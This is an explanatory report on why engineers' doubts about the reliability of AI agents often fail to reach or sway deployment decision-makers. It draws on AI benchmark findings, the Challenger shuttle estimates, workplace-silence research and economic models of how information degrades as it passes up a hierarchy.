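# Getting frontline engineers' doubts about AI reliability to deployment decision-makers

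## What a deployment decision is, and how a doubt reaches it

A deployment decision is the choice to put an artificial intelligence (AI) system into real use, either with customers or in operations where mistakes cost money or hurt people. Later choices to expand, restrict, continue or end that use are also deployment decisions. An organisation can make these decisions about a model it did not build. A bank, an insurer or a benefits office can rent a model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, connect it to its own records and software, and be responsible to its own customers for the results. Such an organisation is an adopting firm, whether it is a company or a public body.

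Frontline engineers build, test, integrate or run the AI system day to day. The decision-maker is the person or committee in the firm with authority to launch, delay, limit or withdraw it. In a small firm they may be the same people. In a large one, several layers of management lie between them, so the engineers who know how the system fails rarely have the power to stop it, and the decision-maker rarely sees the failures firsthand.

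### What each side sees

Suppose a bank is about to launch a customer-service agent, a program built on a language model that talks with customers, looks up their accounts and takes actions such as filing a dispute over a card payment. The engineers, who have spent months with it, remember that it disputed the wrong payment when a customer had two charges from the same shop, and that it once promised a refund date nobody at the bank had set. They fixed the first fault by rewording the prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, but they are not certain the fix holds. A colleague still corrects a handful of records by hand every evening. The engineers also know that the test cases cover only the situations they happened to think of.

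The decision-maker has a one-page status report, a pass rate, a mostly spent budget and a launch date that marketing has already announced. A demonstration went well. The report can still leave out what matters most, even if all of this is accurate.

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much one accurate figure can leave out. It tested seven language models on 120 simulated customer-service tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare and three other regulated fields, and scored each run separately on the business result and the procedure. For example, US rules require a bank that wants written confirmation of a reported error to tell the customer and give the address to send it to. The filed dispute looks identical whether or not the agent did that. Of 140 banking runs, 132 ended in the right result, but only 8 also followed the procedure.

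The marking was strict, since one lapse of any severity failed a run. A language model did part of the marking, and it agreed with a human expert 88 per cent of the time on the 120 runs that both marked. The seven models were also not the strongest on the market, so 8 in 140 can't be taken as a forecast for a real bank. But both counts come from the same conversations, and a status report that gives only the first will show a 94 per cent success rate.

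Experience with a system probably corrects some of this. Übellacker (2025), in *Making Sense of AI Limitations*, interviewed seven people who introduce AI into organisations and found that hands-on experience of its limits made expectations more realistic, but seven interviews are weak evidence.

### Why reliability is hard to summarise

Reliability is how often the system does its task correctly under the conditions it will meet in use, and how bad its failures are. Status reports tend to leave out the second part. An agent that gives the wrong branch opening hours in one conversation out of fifty has the same pass rate as one that closes the wrong account equally often, but the second does far more harm. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is valid only when it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating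 conditions, and evidence. The claim "It scored 94 per cent" lacks at least the definition and the description.

A model's failures can be concentrated in certain tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave language models 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and had each model try every task 20 times. The best performer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, succeeded on 66.5 per cent of individual attempts. It succeeded on all 20 attempts for 47.5 per cent of the tasks and failed at least once on the rest. If it had the same two-in-three chance on every task, it would succeed on all 20 attempts for only about three tasks in 10,000, so its failures are clearly concentrated in some of the tasks. A demonstration that uses only the tasks it always completes will go well however often anyone repeats it, while an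 engineer who has spent a week on the other tasks will give an account that seems to contradict the demonstration.

A score also doesn't carry over from one line of business to another. In the same tests, Claude Opus 5 passed 81 per cent of attempts in retail and 50 per cent in travel bookings, while an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 69 per cent in retail and 8 per cent in car insurance. The bank's customers will make requests that resemble none of its test cases, and nobody knows in advance whether the system will handle them correctly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) breaks reliability into separate questions that a single pass rate can't answer, including whether a system behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it degrades gracefully when conditions shift, and whether it can recognise that it is likely to fail.

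A system can change after a firm approves it, and the approval may then cover a version no longer in use. In tests by Li and colleagues, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra scored 58 per cent on single attempts, against 65 per cent for the older GPT-5.4, so a firm that upgrades its model can end up with a less reliable agent. Pan and colleagues want firms to retest the affected parts whenever the prompt, the model, a tool or a workflow changes, because the old evidence may no longer hold. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) write in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that an agent that stayed within its limits last month can go beyond them this month without anyone at the bank having decided anything.

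Hsu, a former head of the US regulator for national banks, and the other contributors also point out that no published standard sets out how to state what an agent may do, where, and under what controls. A board or risk committee therefore depends on the bank's own description of its agent. The model risk guidance that US banking agencies issued in April 2026 does not cover generative or agentic AI. The contributors propose a short, testable claim for each agent that includes how much it may do alone, on a scale from drafting text for a person to acting without approval inside limits that software enforces. The scheme is still a working draft, but it shows that a deployment decision is seldom a plain yes or no. A loan agent that pauses for a human before it changes any record is a much smaller commitment than one that does not.

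### The five steps

A known failure mode is a specific way of failing that at least one person in the firm has seen or predicted before launch. Five things have to happen for that person's knowledge to change a deployment decision.

1. Someone notices the fault. In the bank, a tester spots that the agent disputed the wrong payment. This is harder than it sounds, because many of the failed runs in the tests by Li and colleagues ended cleanly, after the agent had made valid changes to the records.
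2. That person judges it serious. One wrong dispute in 500 tests might be a quirk, or it might be what will happen to every customer with two similar charges.
3. They say so to somebody with the power to act, or with a line to such a person. Grumbling to the next desk does not count.
4. Someone carries the concern to the decision-maker. The tester's manager has to put it in a report to the programme director, who has to put it before the launch committee, and on the way "disputes the wrong payment" can become "minor accuracy issues, fix under way".
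5. The decision-maker acts on it, by delaying the launch, narrowing what the agent may do or paying for a repair. If the committee hears the concern in full, weighs it and launches unchanged, the doubt has stopped here, rightly or wrongly.

If each step worked four times in five, independently of the others, only about a third of doubts would get through all of them. Repairing one step does not help with doubts that stopped at an earlier one. For example, an excellent reporting line does not help if the tester dismissed the fault. Not every doubt should reach the committee, though, because any software project turns up a great many faults, and a committee that heard about all of them would have trouble picking out the dangerous one.

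### The Challenger estimates

The best-known example of engineers and decision-makers disagreeing about risk comes from NASA. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated, and wrote an appendix to its report titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that working engineers had put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew near 1 in 100 per flight, while management had put it near 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that if management were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

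In a lecture the following year, Feynman (1987) described a meeting about the shuttle's main engines at which he asked three engineers and their manager to write down, separately, the probability that an engine failure would doom a flight. The engineers all wrote something close to 1 in 200. The manager, who had trained as an engineer, wrote that he could not quantify it. When pressed, he said he was 100 per cent confident, minus a tiny amount that he then put at 1 in 100,000.

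The disagreement did not follow rank exactly. For the same engines, engineers at NASA's Marshall center put the chance of failure at 1 in 300 and an independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100, but engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, put it at 1 in 10,000. In the flight-computer software work, by contrast, Feynman found that engineers and managers communicated well and did not relax their standards.

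The official figure had little basis in past flight records. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had gone through nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type that boosted the shuttle, and found 121 failures, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fair estimate for mature designs, and that special care could bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials answered that those rockets had carried no people, and that with a crew the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, traces NASA's habit of not calculating risk to the Moon programme. An analysis there had put the chance of success below 5 per cent, and NASA's administrator ended such calculations because he feared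 the numbers would harm the agency.

Doubts about the fault that destroyed Challenger got through some of the five steps and not others. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and hot gas had been eating into them on earlier flights. Engineers wrote letters about it with phrases like "RED ALERT" in them. But when officials weighed whether Challenger was safe to fly, they noted that the erosion on one earlier flight had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were never meant to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that nobody understood the joint. Officials also counted each flight that came home as evidence that the next would, which he compared to Russian roulette. The workers who assembled the boosters had noticed plenty of problems too, but they had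 to report them in writing, and many did not know how to write a good memo. The night before the launch, engineers argued against flying in the cold, but managers went ahead.

The low estimate also influenced other decisions. Senior officials told Ullian not to fit the explosive charges that would let ground control destroy a shuttle falling towards a city, because they considered the vehicle so safe. Feynman thought the most serious consequence was that NASA had encouraged ordinary citizens to fly on the shuttle as if it were an airliner. Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, was aboard Challenger. In the appendix, Feynman offered two explanations for management's number but did not choose between them. Either NASA was assuring the government of its perfection to protect its funding, or its managers sincerely believed the figure, which would mean they and their engineers were barely communicating.

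After the accident NASA redesigned the boosters, set up a safety office that reported directly to the administrator, and resumed calculating risk, which it put at roughly 1 in 100. By Jones's count, the shuttle had flown 133 successful missions when it retired in 2011, and two had ended in losses, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. If the true risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about 39 per cent. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been a little under one in a million.

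The engineers also underestimated the risk. When NASA recalculated the early risks with 30 years of flight experience, it got 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next sixteen, which ended with Challenger. By the end of the programme the risk was 1 in 90. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) takes these numbers from the newspaper Florida Today and quotes the shuttle programme's manager as saying that nobody could have known them at the time. Management was therefore wrong by a factor of about 10,000 and the engineers by a factor of about ten, but the engineers could not have proved their case at the time.

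Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the shuttle's risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main causes, and fell substantially only after the accidents. Meanwhile, according to The New York Times' *NASA Puts Shuttle Mission's Risk at 1 in 100* (2005), NASA put the odds of disaster at 1 in 50 when flights resumed in 1988 and at 1 in 254 ten years later. Some of that improvement reflected real repairs. After the Columbia accident, NASA raised its estimate to about 1 in 100.

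### Four views of why doubts fail to change the decision

If engineers see faults and keep quiet, the firm needs to make speaking up safe and worth the trouble. If they speak up but the warning weakens as it passes through each layer of management, the firm needs a route that skips those layers. If leaders hear the full warning and launch anyway, better communication will change little, and someone other than the person responsible for the launch date needs the power to stop the launch. If leaders are often right to discount the doubts, because engineers see every fault up close but little of what a delay would cost, the firm needs better evidence of how often and how badly the system fails, so that the serious doubts stand out.

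## First view: engineers see the faults and keep quiet

The tester who saw the bank's agent dispute the wrong payment can reword the prompt, check that the fault has gone and tell nobody outside the team. Researchers who study silence at work think that people in this position often do this, and that the choice is reasonable from their point of view. They define silence as deliberately withholding a problem, doubt or idea from someone with the power to act on it. A tester who didn't notice the wrong payment, or thought it trivial, is not being silent in this sense.

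People dislike bringing bad news to anyone. The psychologists Rosen and Tesser named this the "mum effect" in 1970. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) concluded from later research that a difference in rank makes the effect stronger. The tester would therefore feel some reluctance to tell the programme director about the payment even in a bank that had never punished anyone for speaking up.

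### How silence becomes normal

Morrison and Milliken's *Organizational Silence* (2000) tries to explain why most people in a firm keep quiet about the same problem, rather than why one nervous employee does. It offers a theoretical model drawn from earlier research on managers and groups. *Sounds of Silence*, their shorter version for general readers, begins the explanation at the top of the firm. Managers fear negative feedback, particularly from subordinates, whose criticism they see as less accurate and more threatening than criticism from their own bosses. Many also believe, though they would seldom say so, that employees look after themselves and can't be trusted, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of health and dissent a sign of trouble.

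Managers then act on these fears and beliefs. They keep decisions to themselves and give staff few ways to pass opinions upwards. When somebody objects to a change, they assume that the objector feels threatened by it or hasn't understood it. They tend to seek views from people who already agree with them. In the bank, a programme director could do the same without meaning any harm, by collecting comments on the agent from its keenest supporters and mistaking the tester's objection for worry about being automated out of a job.

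Employees watch and compare notes, and although much of what they know is second-hand, they gradually come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. Morrison and Milliken call this a climate of silence. The belief can be exaggerated. If a colleague criticises a plan and then misses a promotion, people may conclude that the criticism was the reason, whether or not it was, and the story spreads. Managers see that staff don't contribute, which confirms their low opinion of them, and may mistake the silence for agreement.

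Morrison and Milliken expected this to happen most in firms with many layers of management, a long-serving top team, a strong focus on controlling costs, or executives hired from outside. They cited a survey by the magazine Industry Week, in which only 29 per cent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. The model is hard to test because people who keep quiet about problems also keep quiet about the climate. They also suggested that managers from cultures with strong respect for rank would feel more threatened by criticism from below. Later evidence on culture is mixed. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2022), a review of the research since 2014, describes a study across 33 countries in which stronger respect for rank went with more silence out of resignation or concern for others, but not with more silence out of fear.

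### Fear and futility

Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes at a large city university. They worked in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise with a superior an issue they thought important. About half said they generally felt comfortable speaking to people above them, and 23 per cent said flatly that they did not.

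Most of the reasons they gave were fears. Thirty per cent feared being seen as a troublemaker, tattletale or complainer, 27.5 per cent feared damaging a relationship, and 22.5 per cent feared losing a job or promotion. A quarter thought speaking up would make no difference, a motive researchers call futility. The order means little, because with 40 interviewees only three people separate the most common fear from the fear of losing a job or promotion. But a firm that promises not to punish anyone for reporting a fault addresses only some of these worries.

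People feared being labelled a troublemaker largely because of the effect on their work. Milliken and colleagues describe how someone with that label loses credibility, is then left out of discussions, then has trouble getting the cooperation the job depends on, and finally does the job worse. A research engineer in their sample had kept quiet because a partner in the firm gave him access to a lot of information, and he "did not want to rock the boat". Engineers on an AI project similarly depend on other people for data, computing time and code review.

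Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same issue and felt the same unease. Some had become cautious after raising a concern and being badly received, and others after seeing what happened to someone else who did.

Fear may be too strong a word for much of this. For *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), Detert and Edmondson interviewed employees of a large corporation and found that they had unwritten rules about when speaking up is risky or improper, and applied them even to suggestions that would help the firm. A survey then tested how common such rules are, and two further studies built measures of five of them. Those measures predicted silence even after the researchers accounted for other factors. Speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place", according to the paper as quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*.

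A summary on the blog *From the pages* (2012) lists five reasons employees keep quiet. They assume the boss identifies with whatever they would be criticising. They think they need solid data or a solution before speaking. They don't go over the boss's head, they don't embarrass the boss, and they expect speaking up to hurt their careers.

The rule about solid data seems especially ill-suited to AI systems. The bank's tester has seen one wrong dispute in 500 tests and has a reworded prompt that might fix the problem. Good evidence either way would take thousands more test conversations or a few weeks of use by real customers, and by then the agent will have launched. An engineer trained to respect evidence could keep quiet about the agent out of conscientiousness. The rule against embarrassing the boss also discourages raising the problem at the launch meeting.

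Employees who felt they had little power compared with others at work also withheld more, according to research with Caitlin Pan that Morrison and See report in *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. The research combined a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. The effect was much smaller among employees who saw their supervisor as open to input. In an interview excerpted in NYU Stern's *Profs Elizabeth Morrison and Kelly See's research on employee silence*, Morrison explains that people who feel powerless are less likely to believe that speaking up will make a difference, so they ask themselves why they should bother.

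An open supervisor may not be enough when the decision is made two or three levels higher. Detert and Treviño's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (2010) examines how supervisors and "skip-level" leaders, the people above an employee's own supervisor, influence whether employees speak up. For the bank's tester, the programme director and the launch committee are skip-level leaders. The tester may trust the team's manager completely but know the committee only through gossip about how it treated the last person who brought it a problem.

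### Whether the fear is justified

In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, Burris (2012) compared employees who challenge the way things are done with employees who speak in support of it. In one field study and two experiments, managers rated the challengers as worse performers and were less willing to back their ideas. *Upward Communication*, from the Institute for Public Relations, describes the designs, including a field study that used data from store managers and their supervisors in 281 restaurants. Taken alone, the field study can't show that the challenge caused the low rating, since people who are doing badly may have more to complain about.

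The experiments address part of that objection. In one, 45 MBA students and working professionals played the manager and read material in which an employee either challenged or supported existing practice. They judged the challenger less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer. In the other, 51 teams of four undergraduates, each with a different management role, planned the supply strategy for a small bookshop chain's new music department. Again, students who challenged received lower ratings and less support for their suggestions. Students planning for a fictional bookshop are very different from a bank's launch committee, but the result agrees with the one from the restaurants.

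People who speak up risk more than low ratings. *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025), a review of what happens to them afterwards, lists rejection, disparagement and even ostracism among the risks. A manager who feels threatened may turn the idea down, and the refusal can then lower the speaker's standing with colleagues. The review distinguishes suggesting an improvement from pointing out something harmful, which may be riskier because it puts listeners on the defensive and hides the speaker's good intentions. Raising a doubt about an AI system's reliability is nearly always the second type.

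Not every manager reacts this way. Fast, Burris and Bartel (2014), in *Managing to Stay in the Dark*, found in two studies that managers who doubted their own ability to manage were the ones who tried to minimise employees' input. Neither study concerned AI, but a manager who has taken charge of an AI programme without ever having built such a system could easily feel that kind of doubt. According to *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard*, earlier research had found both good and bad outcomes for employees who speak up. Employees are therefore probably right that challenging a boss hurts them on average, but often wrong about how much it would hurt them with a particular boss. They seldom find out, because they would have to speak up to do so.

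### Evidence from AI work

Few of these studies looked at people who build AI. *Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) is an exception. It examines what gives a team member "license to critique", meaning the freedom to raise a concern that the company's own guidelines don't already list. The 16 participants were three teams from two multinational companies and, for comparison, a group of activists. Each team spent an hour and a half playing a card game called *What Could Go Wrong?*, in which players match an automated technology, such as food delivery, with an awkward user or event, such as a blind customer or a swarm of locusts, and discuss the result. Nearly all the players then gave individual interviews comparing the game with their usual discussions at work.

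Power within the team and ideas about "scope" (which concerns belong to the project) affected what people were willing to raise. The game broadened what people discussed, but Widder and colleagues thought it unlikely to change any product, because nothing in the game was at stake. They thought it might help people find colleagues who shared their misgivings.

A subtler obstacle than fear is that the official process may not cover an engineer's doubt. Widder and colleagues drew on earlier work that found AI workers were afraid of being "labeled a troublemaker" for pressing concerns about fairness. That work suggested a checklist might help, since an engineer can raise an item on the official list without seeming to pick a fight. Widder and colleagues worried about concerns the list leaves out. If the bank's launch checklist covers accuracy, privacy and bias, the tester can easily report the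 pass rate, but the checklist has no place for a doubt about whether the bank should let the agent file disputes at all.

The study is small and only partly about engineers. Twelve of the 16 participants worked for companies, most of them as research scientists, and two had the title of research engineer. The subject was ethics, where people can disagree about what counts as a problem, whereas a payment disputed in error is plainly wrong. Many other teams refused to take part because their work was too sensitive, so the participants may well have been more open than those who refused.

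The numbers people usually quote come from a much larger survey. The research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 1,200 executives and 1,200 employees between December 2025 and January 2026 for WRITER, a company that sells AI agents to businesses. According to HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work*, 28 per cent of the employees had seen AI tools at work produce output that was dangerously wrong, unethical or biased. Thirty per cent felt unsafe raising such problems inside the company, for fear of retaliation, while 90 per cent of the executives thought staff were comfortable doing so.

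These figures come from HRreview's account of the survey. WRITER's press release and web summaries do not include them. The accounts also differ on where the survey took place. HRreview puts all 2,400 respondents in the UK. WRITER's press release (2026) lists the US, the UK, Ireland, Benelux, France and Germany, but its report page, *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026), omits Ireland and Benelux and adds Australia.

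The employees were not engineers. Another WRITER article, *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), describes them as non-technical, and the company's report page lists six departments, including finance, legal, marketing and sales. Half of them were managers. They used AI tools, so the 28 per cent reflects errors that reached users, and the 30 per cent reflects whether users dared to report them. Engineers may feel safer reporting faults because finding them is their job, or less safe because the system is their boss's project.

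The 30 and 90 per cent figures also conflict less than they seem to. If 30 per cent of employees felt unsafe, up to 70 per cent did not, so an executive who says employees are comfortable raising concerns could be right about most of them. WRITER does not say it matched executives with employees from the same firms, so nobody can tell how many executives were wrong about their own staff. The published figures do not show whether the people who had seen bad output were the same people who felt unsafe. If the two were unrelated, about 8 per cent of employees would be in both groups, and an executive who was right about most of the staff could still hear nothing from that 8 per cent.

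The fear of retaliation may have little to do with AI. In a survey by the law firm Outten & Golden, reported by Fair Play Talks, a third of US employees said fear of negative consequences would stop them from reporting unethical or illegal conduct of any kind. But WRITER's other results suggest one reason for caution that is specific to AI. Sixty per cent of the executives said they planned to lay off employees who can't or won't use AI, and 77 per cent said people who refuse to become proficient would not be considered for promotion. In a firm with such a policy, an employee who says the new tool gives dangerous answers could easily look like one who doesn't want to use it.

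WRITER sells tools that promise companies more control over their AI, so it has an interest in the results, and the survey was partly publicity. In Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study*, a WRITER vice-president praises an earlier joint survey for earning more than 100 media hits in four weeks. That doesn't make the answers false, but it is a reason to treat the 28, 30 and 90 per cent figures as rough indications.

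### What silence is worth

A launch committee that has heard no objections will usually be somewhat reassured. How reassured it should be depends on how likely the engineers were to speak up if something was wrong.

Suppose that 20 per cent of the AI systems that reach the bank's committee have a serious fault, and that engineers raise false alarms about 10 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 200 would have a serious fault, and the committee would hear no warning about 720 of the 800 sound ones. The table shows what happens to the 200 faulty systems as the engineers become less willing to speak. All the numbers are invented.

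| Chance that engineers report a serious fault | Faulty launches with no warning | Sound launches with no warning | Chance of a serious fault when the committee hears nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60 | 720 | 8% |
| 30% | 140 | 720 | 16% |
| 10% | 180 | 720 | 20% |

In the top row, silence lowers the estimated risk from 20 per cent to about 8. In the middle row, it lowers the estimate only to about 16. In the bottom row, engineers are as likely to complain about a sound system as about a faulty one, so silence should not change the estimate. In all three cases, the committee sees only that nobody has objected. If it believes that its engineers speak up 70 per cent of the time and the truth is 30 per cent, it will think the risk is about half what it is. Executives who overestimate how comfortable their staff feel speaking up would make this mistake.

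Asking more people helps less than it seems to. If five engineers would each see any fault, and each independently had a 30 per cent chance of reporting it and a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm when there was none, silence from all five would lower the risk to about 7 per cent. But most people in the 2003 interviews said their colleagues were keeping quiet about the same thing. If the five engineers take their cue from one another, silence from all five is hardly better evidence than silence from one, and the risk stays close to 16 per cent.

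The example sets the false alarm rate at 10 per cent in every row, which is probably too high for the quiet firm. Engineers who keep well-founded doubts to themselves would probably keep most of their mistaken ones to themselves too. Suppose false alarms fell to 2 per cent while the chance of engineers reporting a real fault stayed at 30 per cent. The risk after silence would still be about 15 per cent, but a warning would mean a serious fault 79 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent in the talkative firm in the top row. A committee that seldom hears objections should therefore take one very seriously when it comes.

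Nobody has measured what share of the serious faults engineers know about in AI systems they report to someone with power to act, and that is the figure that matters most here. The committee in the example would have to estimate it. It could review the faults found after earlier launches and count how many an engineer had already known about, and how many of those had been reported to the committee before launch.

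### How well the view fits engineers

The research supports the claim that silence is common at work, but offers much less evidence that it is the main reason engineers' doubts fail to stop a launch.

Most of the evidence for this view is self-reported. The 85 per cent in the 2003 interviews had felt unable to raise something at least once, and they had been in their current jobs for four years on average. Someone who kept quiet once in four years may have spoken up nearly all the rest of the time. The interviewees were also fairly young and were relying on memory. Milliken and colleagues suspected that the 85 per cent figure was, if anything, too low, because MBA students like to think of themselves as people who speak up.

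A bigger difficulty is that people find some subjects harder to raise than others, and technical faults seem to be among the easier ones. Most of the interviewees who could speak only to certain people or about certain things said they could talk about their own tasks and projects. They more often avoided talking about pay or the competence of a colleague or boss, and 37.5 per cent said they couldn't raise concerns about competence. Still, 35 per cent felt unable to mention problems with how the organisation worked, and a man at a non-profit said of gaps in research that "we generally don't say anything to the directors of the projects".

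Morrison's review defines voice as informal and discretionary communication, which leaves out much of what engineers do. Reporting defects is part of a tester's job, and adding the wrong payment to the team's defect log takes no courage. Telling the committee that the bank isn't ready to launch is harder, because it means challenging a decision and embarrassing a manager without proof. An engineer might well do the first and avoid the second. The firm would then have a record of the fault but not of the engineer's opinion that it should delay the launch. If that is the usual pattern, the research on silence applies much more to engineers' judgements about a launch than to their knowledge of faults. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Morrison also points out that the standard questionnaires don't ask about raising misconduct or fraud, so the field has surprisingly little evidence on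 the most serious cases.

Some of the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed had gone silent after raising a concern. One, who worked in information systems, said he had questioned some policies, heard that he was turning into a troublemaker, and became a "yes man" because he couldn't afford to lose his job. Another, at an electronics firm, complained that part of a system didn't work properly and that "nobody in Texas is responding". Both men fell silent after someone handled their concern badly. A later survey would count them as silent employees, and their managers might conclude that they needed encouragement to speak. The engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol who worried about Challenger's booster joints had spoken up before the launch, so the research on silence does little to explain why the launch went ahead. It may describe the assembly workers better, since many of their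 observations never got into a memo.

The usual remedy is psychological safety, a team's shared belief that speaking up won't be punished or held against anyone. It is most relevant to the kind of speaking up that engineers need to do because, as Morrison noted in an earlier review, also called *Employee Voice and Silence*, safety is tied more closely to raising problems than to offering suggestions. But Morrison also describes 2021 work by Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, who combined the results of earlier studies and followed employees for six months. They found that how much people withheld depended most on whether they felt safe, while how much they spoke up depended most on whether they thought it would have an effect.

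Engineers who feel safe may therefore withhold fewer concerns but press them no harder, because they still expect speaking up to change nothing. Morrison's review also reports that supervisors give high-status employees more credit for speaking up, even when lower-status colleagues do it more often. A junior tester on a friendly, open team might raise the wrong payment at every weekly meeting, but the people who decide about the launch might never attend.

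## Second view: warnings are sent and weaken on the way up

The bank's tester might report the wrong payment the same afternoon, and the team's manager might put the test results in the weekly report, yet the launch committee might still approve the agent without having heard about the payment. People who think the problem lies between the speaker and the decision-maker believe this happens often. Reports lose detail whenever someone summarises them, and the people who write the summaries usually want the project to go well, so a warning can be lost without anyone hiding it.

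### From a list of failures to a green mark

Suppose the tester runs 500 conversations and the agent fails in 30. The tester sends the manager a list of the 30, with a sentence on each. Most of the failures are minor, such as asking for the same detail twice. In one, the agent disputes the wrong payment. Only two of the 500 simulated customers had two charges from the same shop, so the agent got half of those cases wrong. The tester notes this beside the entry.

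The manager's report to the programme director has one line on testing, "94 per cent pass rate, target 90". The director's slide for the launch committee has eight rows, each marked red, amber or green. Testing is marked green because the pass rate is above the target.

Both summaries are accurate, but the committee can't reconstruct the list from the green mark, and the list included the one fact that might have changed its mind. If 10,000 customers a month ask the agent to dispute a payment, and 2 per cent of them have two similar charges, an agent that gets half of those wrong will dispute about 100 wrong payments a month. Two test conversations are far too few to establish that rate, but they are a good reason to run another fifty before the launch, and a coloured mark can't convey that.

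In a worse case, which software developers call "green shifting", the colour itself improves on the way up. A writer in Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, had learned the term from two people at a conference in Belgium in 2005. *Project Status Reports*, on the consultant Scott Ambler's website, describes a project whose team reported red. The project manager reported yellow to be safe, and his own manager reported green to the chief information officer, who could find out what was happening only by asking people on the project. This is one consultant's anecdote, but economists had predicted something like it decades earlier.

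### How much survives each handover

In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), the economist Anthony Downs set out a general theory of how large organisations make decisions. As the Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* paraphrases him, he claimed that when many officials pass information along and each condenses it a little, the final version differs greatly from the original.

Oliver Williamson expressed the idea mathematically the same year in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, which van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) quote at length in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings from one person to the next. In one, eighteen people each copied the previous person's sketch, and a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat. Bartlett noticed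 that people could be quite satisfied with their own copies and believe they had left out only unimportant things.

Williamson assumed that a fixed fraction survives each handover and that nobody later restores what was lost. The fraction measures how much of a superior's intentions a subordinate carries out, but Williamson applied the same reasoning to data travelling upwards. If the fraction is *a* and the firm has *n* levels, the top receives *a* to the power *n* − 1. If *a* is 0.8, 64 per cent is left after two handovers, 51 after three and 41 after four. The bank's warning is handed over three times, from the tester to the manager, the director and then the committee, so 51 per cent would arrive. A larger bank would probably also have a division head, which would add a fourth handover and leave 41 per cent.

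Cutting the handovers from four to two raises that result from 41 per cent to 64. Keeping all four but halving the loss at each, from 20 per cent to 10, raises it to 66. A bank that can't reorganise its management could therefore gain about as much by making each report more faithful, for instance by attaching the tester's original list to every summary.

Removing layers also gives each manager more people to listen to, so more may be lost in each conversation. A hundred workers need four levels if each manager handles five people, but only three if each handles ten. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn point out that the net effect can be positive or negative.

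The assumption that nobody restores lost content is also doubtful for warnings, because a programme director who used to be a tester might see "94 per cent" and ask about the other 6. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend the assumption by saying that it would be odd for a garbled instruction to come right further down the line. It is also uncertain whether people pass on less as the hierarchy grows. According to Reitzig and Maciejovsky, information economists expect middle managers in taller firms to pass more suggestions up, so that the firm doesn't miss good ones. Psychologists expect them to pass fewer up, because the managers worry about how superiors will judge them and feel they have little control.

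### When the messenger has a stake

Williamson thought the loss would occur even if everyone in the firm wanted the same thing, and would be greater if they didn't. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) calculates how much greater, using a mathematical model of an informed messenger and a decision-maker with slightly different aims.

In their best-known example, applied to the bank, the programme director knows how ready the agent is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the committee knows only that every score is equally likely. The committee wants its response to match the true score, where 0 means cancelling the agent and 100 means launching it without limits. The director wants the committee to respond as if the score were 5 points higher. The director can send any message without penalty, and the committee can't check it.

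The committee can't rely on an exact score here. If it believed the score, the director would add 5 points. The committee would then learn to subtract 5, and the director would add more. In the most informative outcome the model allows, the director can send only three different messages, which mean roughly "0 to 13", "13 to 47" and "47 to 100". The director has no reason to lie about these. For example, if the true score is 40, the director would like a response of 45. The middle message produces a response of 30, and the top one produces 73, which is further from 45.

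The three messages are much like red, amber and green, and green covers everything from an agent that is barely half ready to one that is perfect. Nobody has deceived the committee, and it knows what green means, but it still can't tell those two agents apart. The messages get coarser as the director's interests diverge from the committee's. If the director wants 10 extra points, only two messages are possible, with the line between them at 30. At 25 points or more, the director's messages carry no information. These results assume the committee can't check what the director says, so they don't apply to a test log that its members can open themselves.

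Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) covers a different situation, in which a boss judges subordinates' work by comparing it with the boss's own opinion, as is natural when good work is hard to measure. A subordinate who can guess that opinion then has a reason to move the report towards it, even if the boss has nothing against criticism. If the programme director has said in public that the agent is nearly ready, a manager who reports otherwise may look like someone who tested it badly. The director may then mistake the manager's agreement for independent confirmation.

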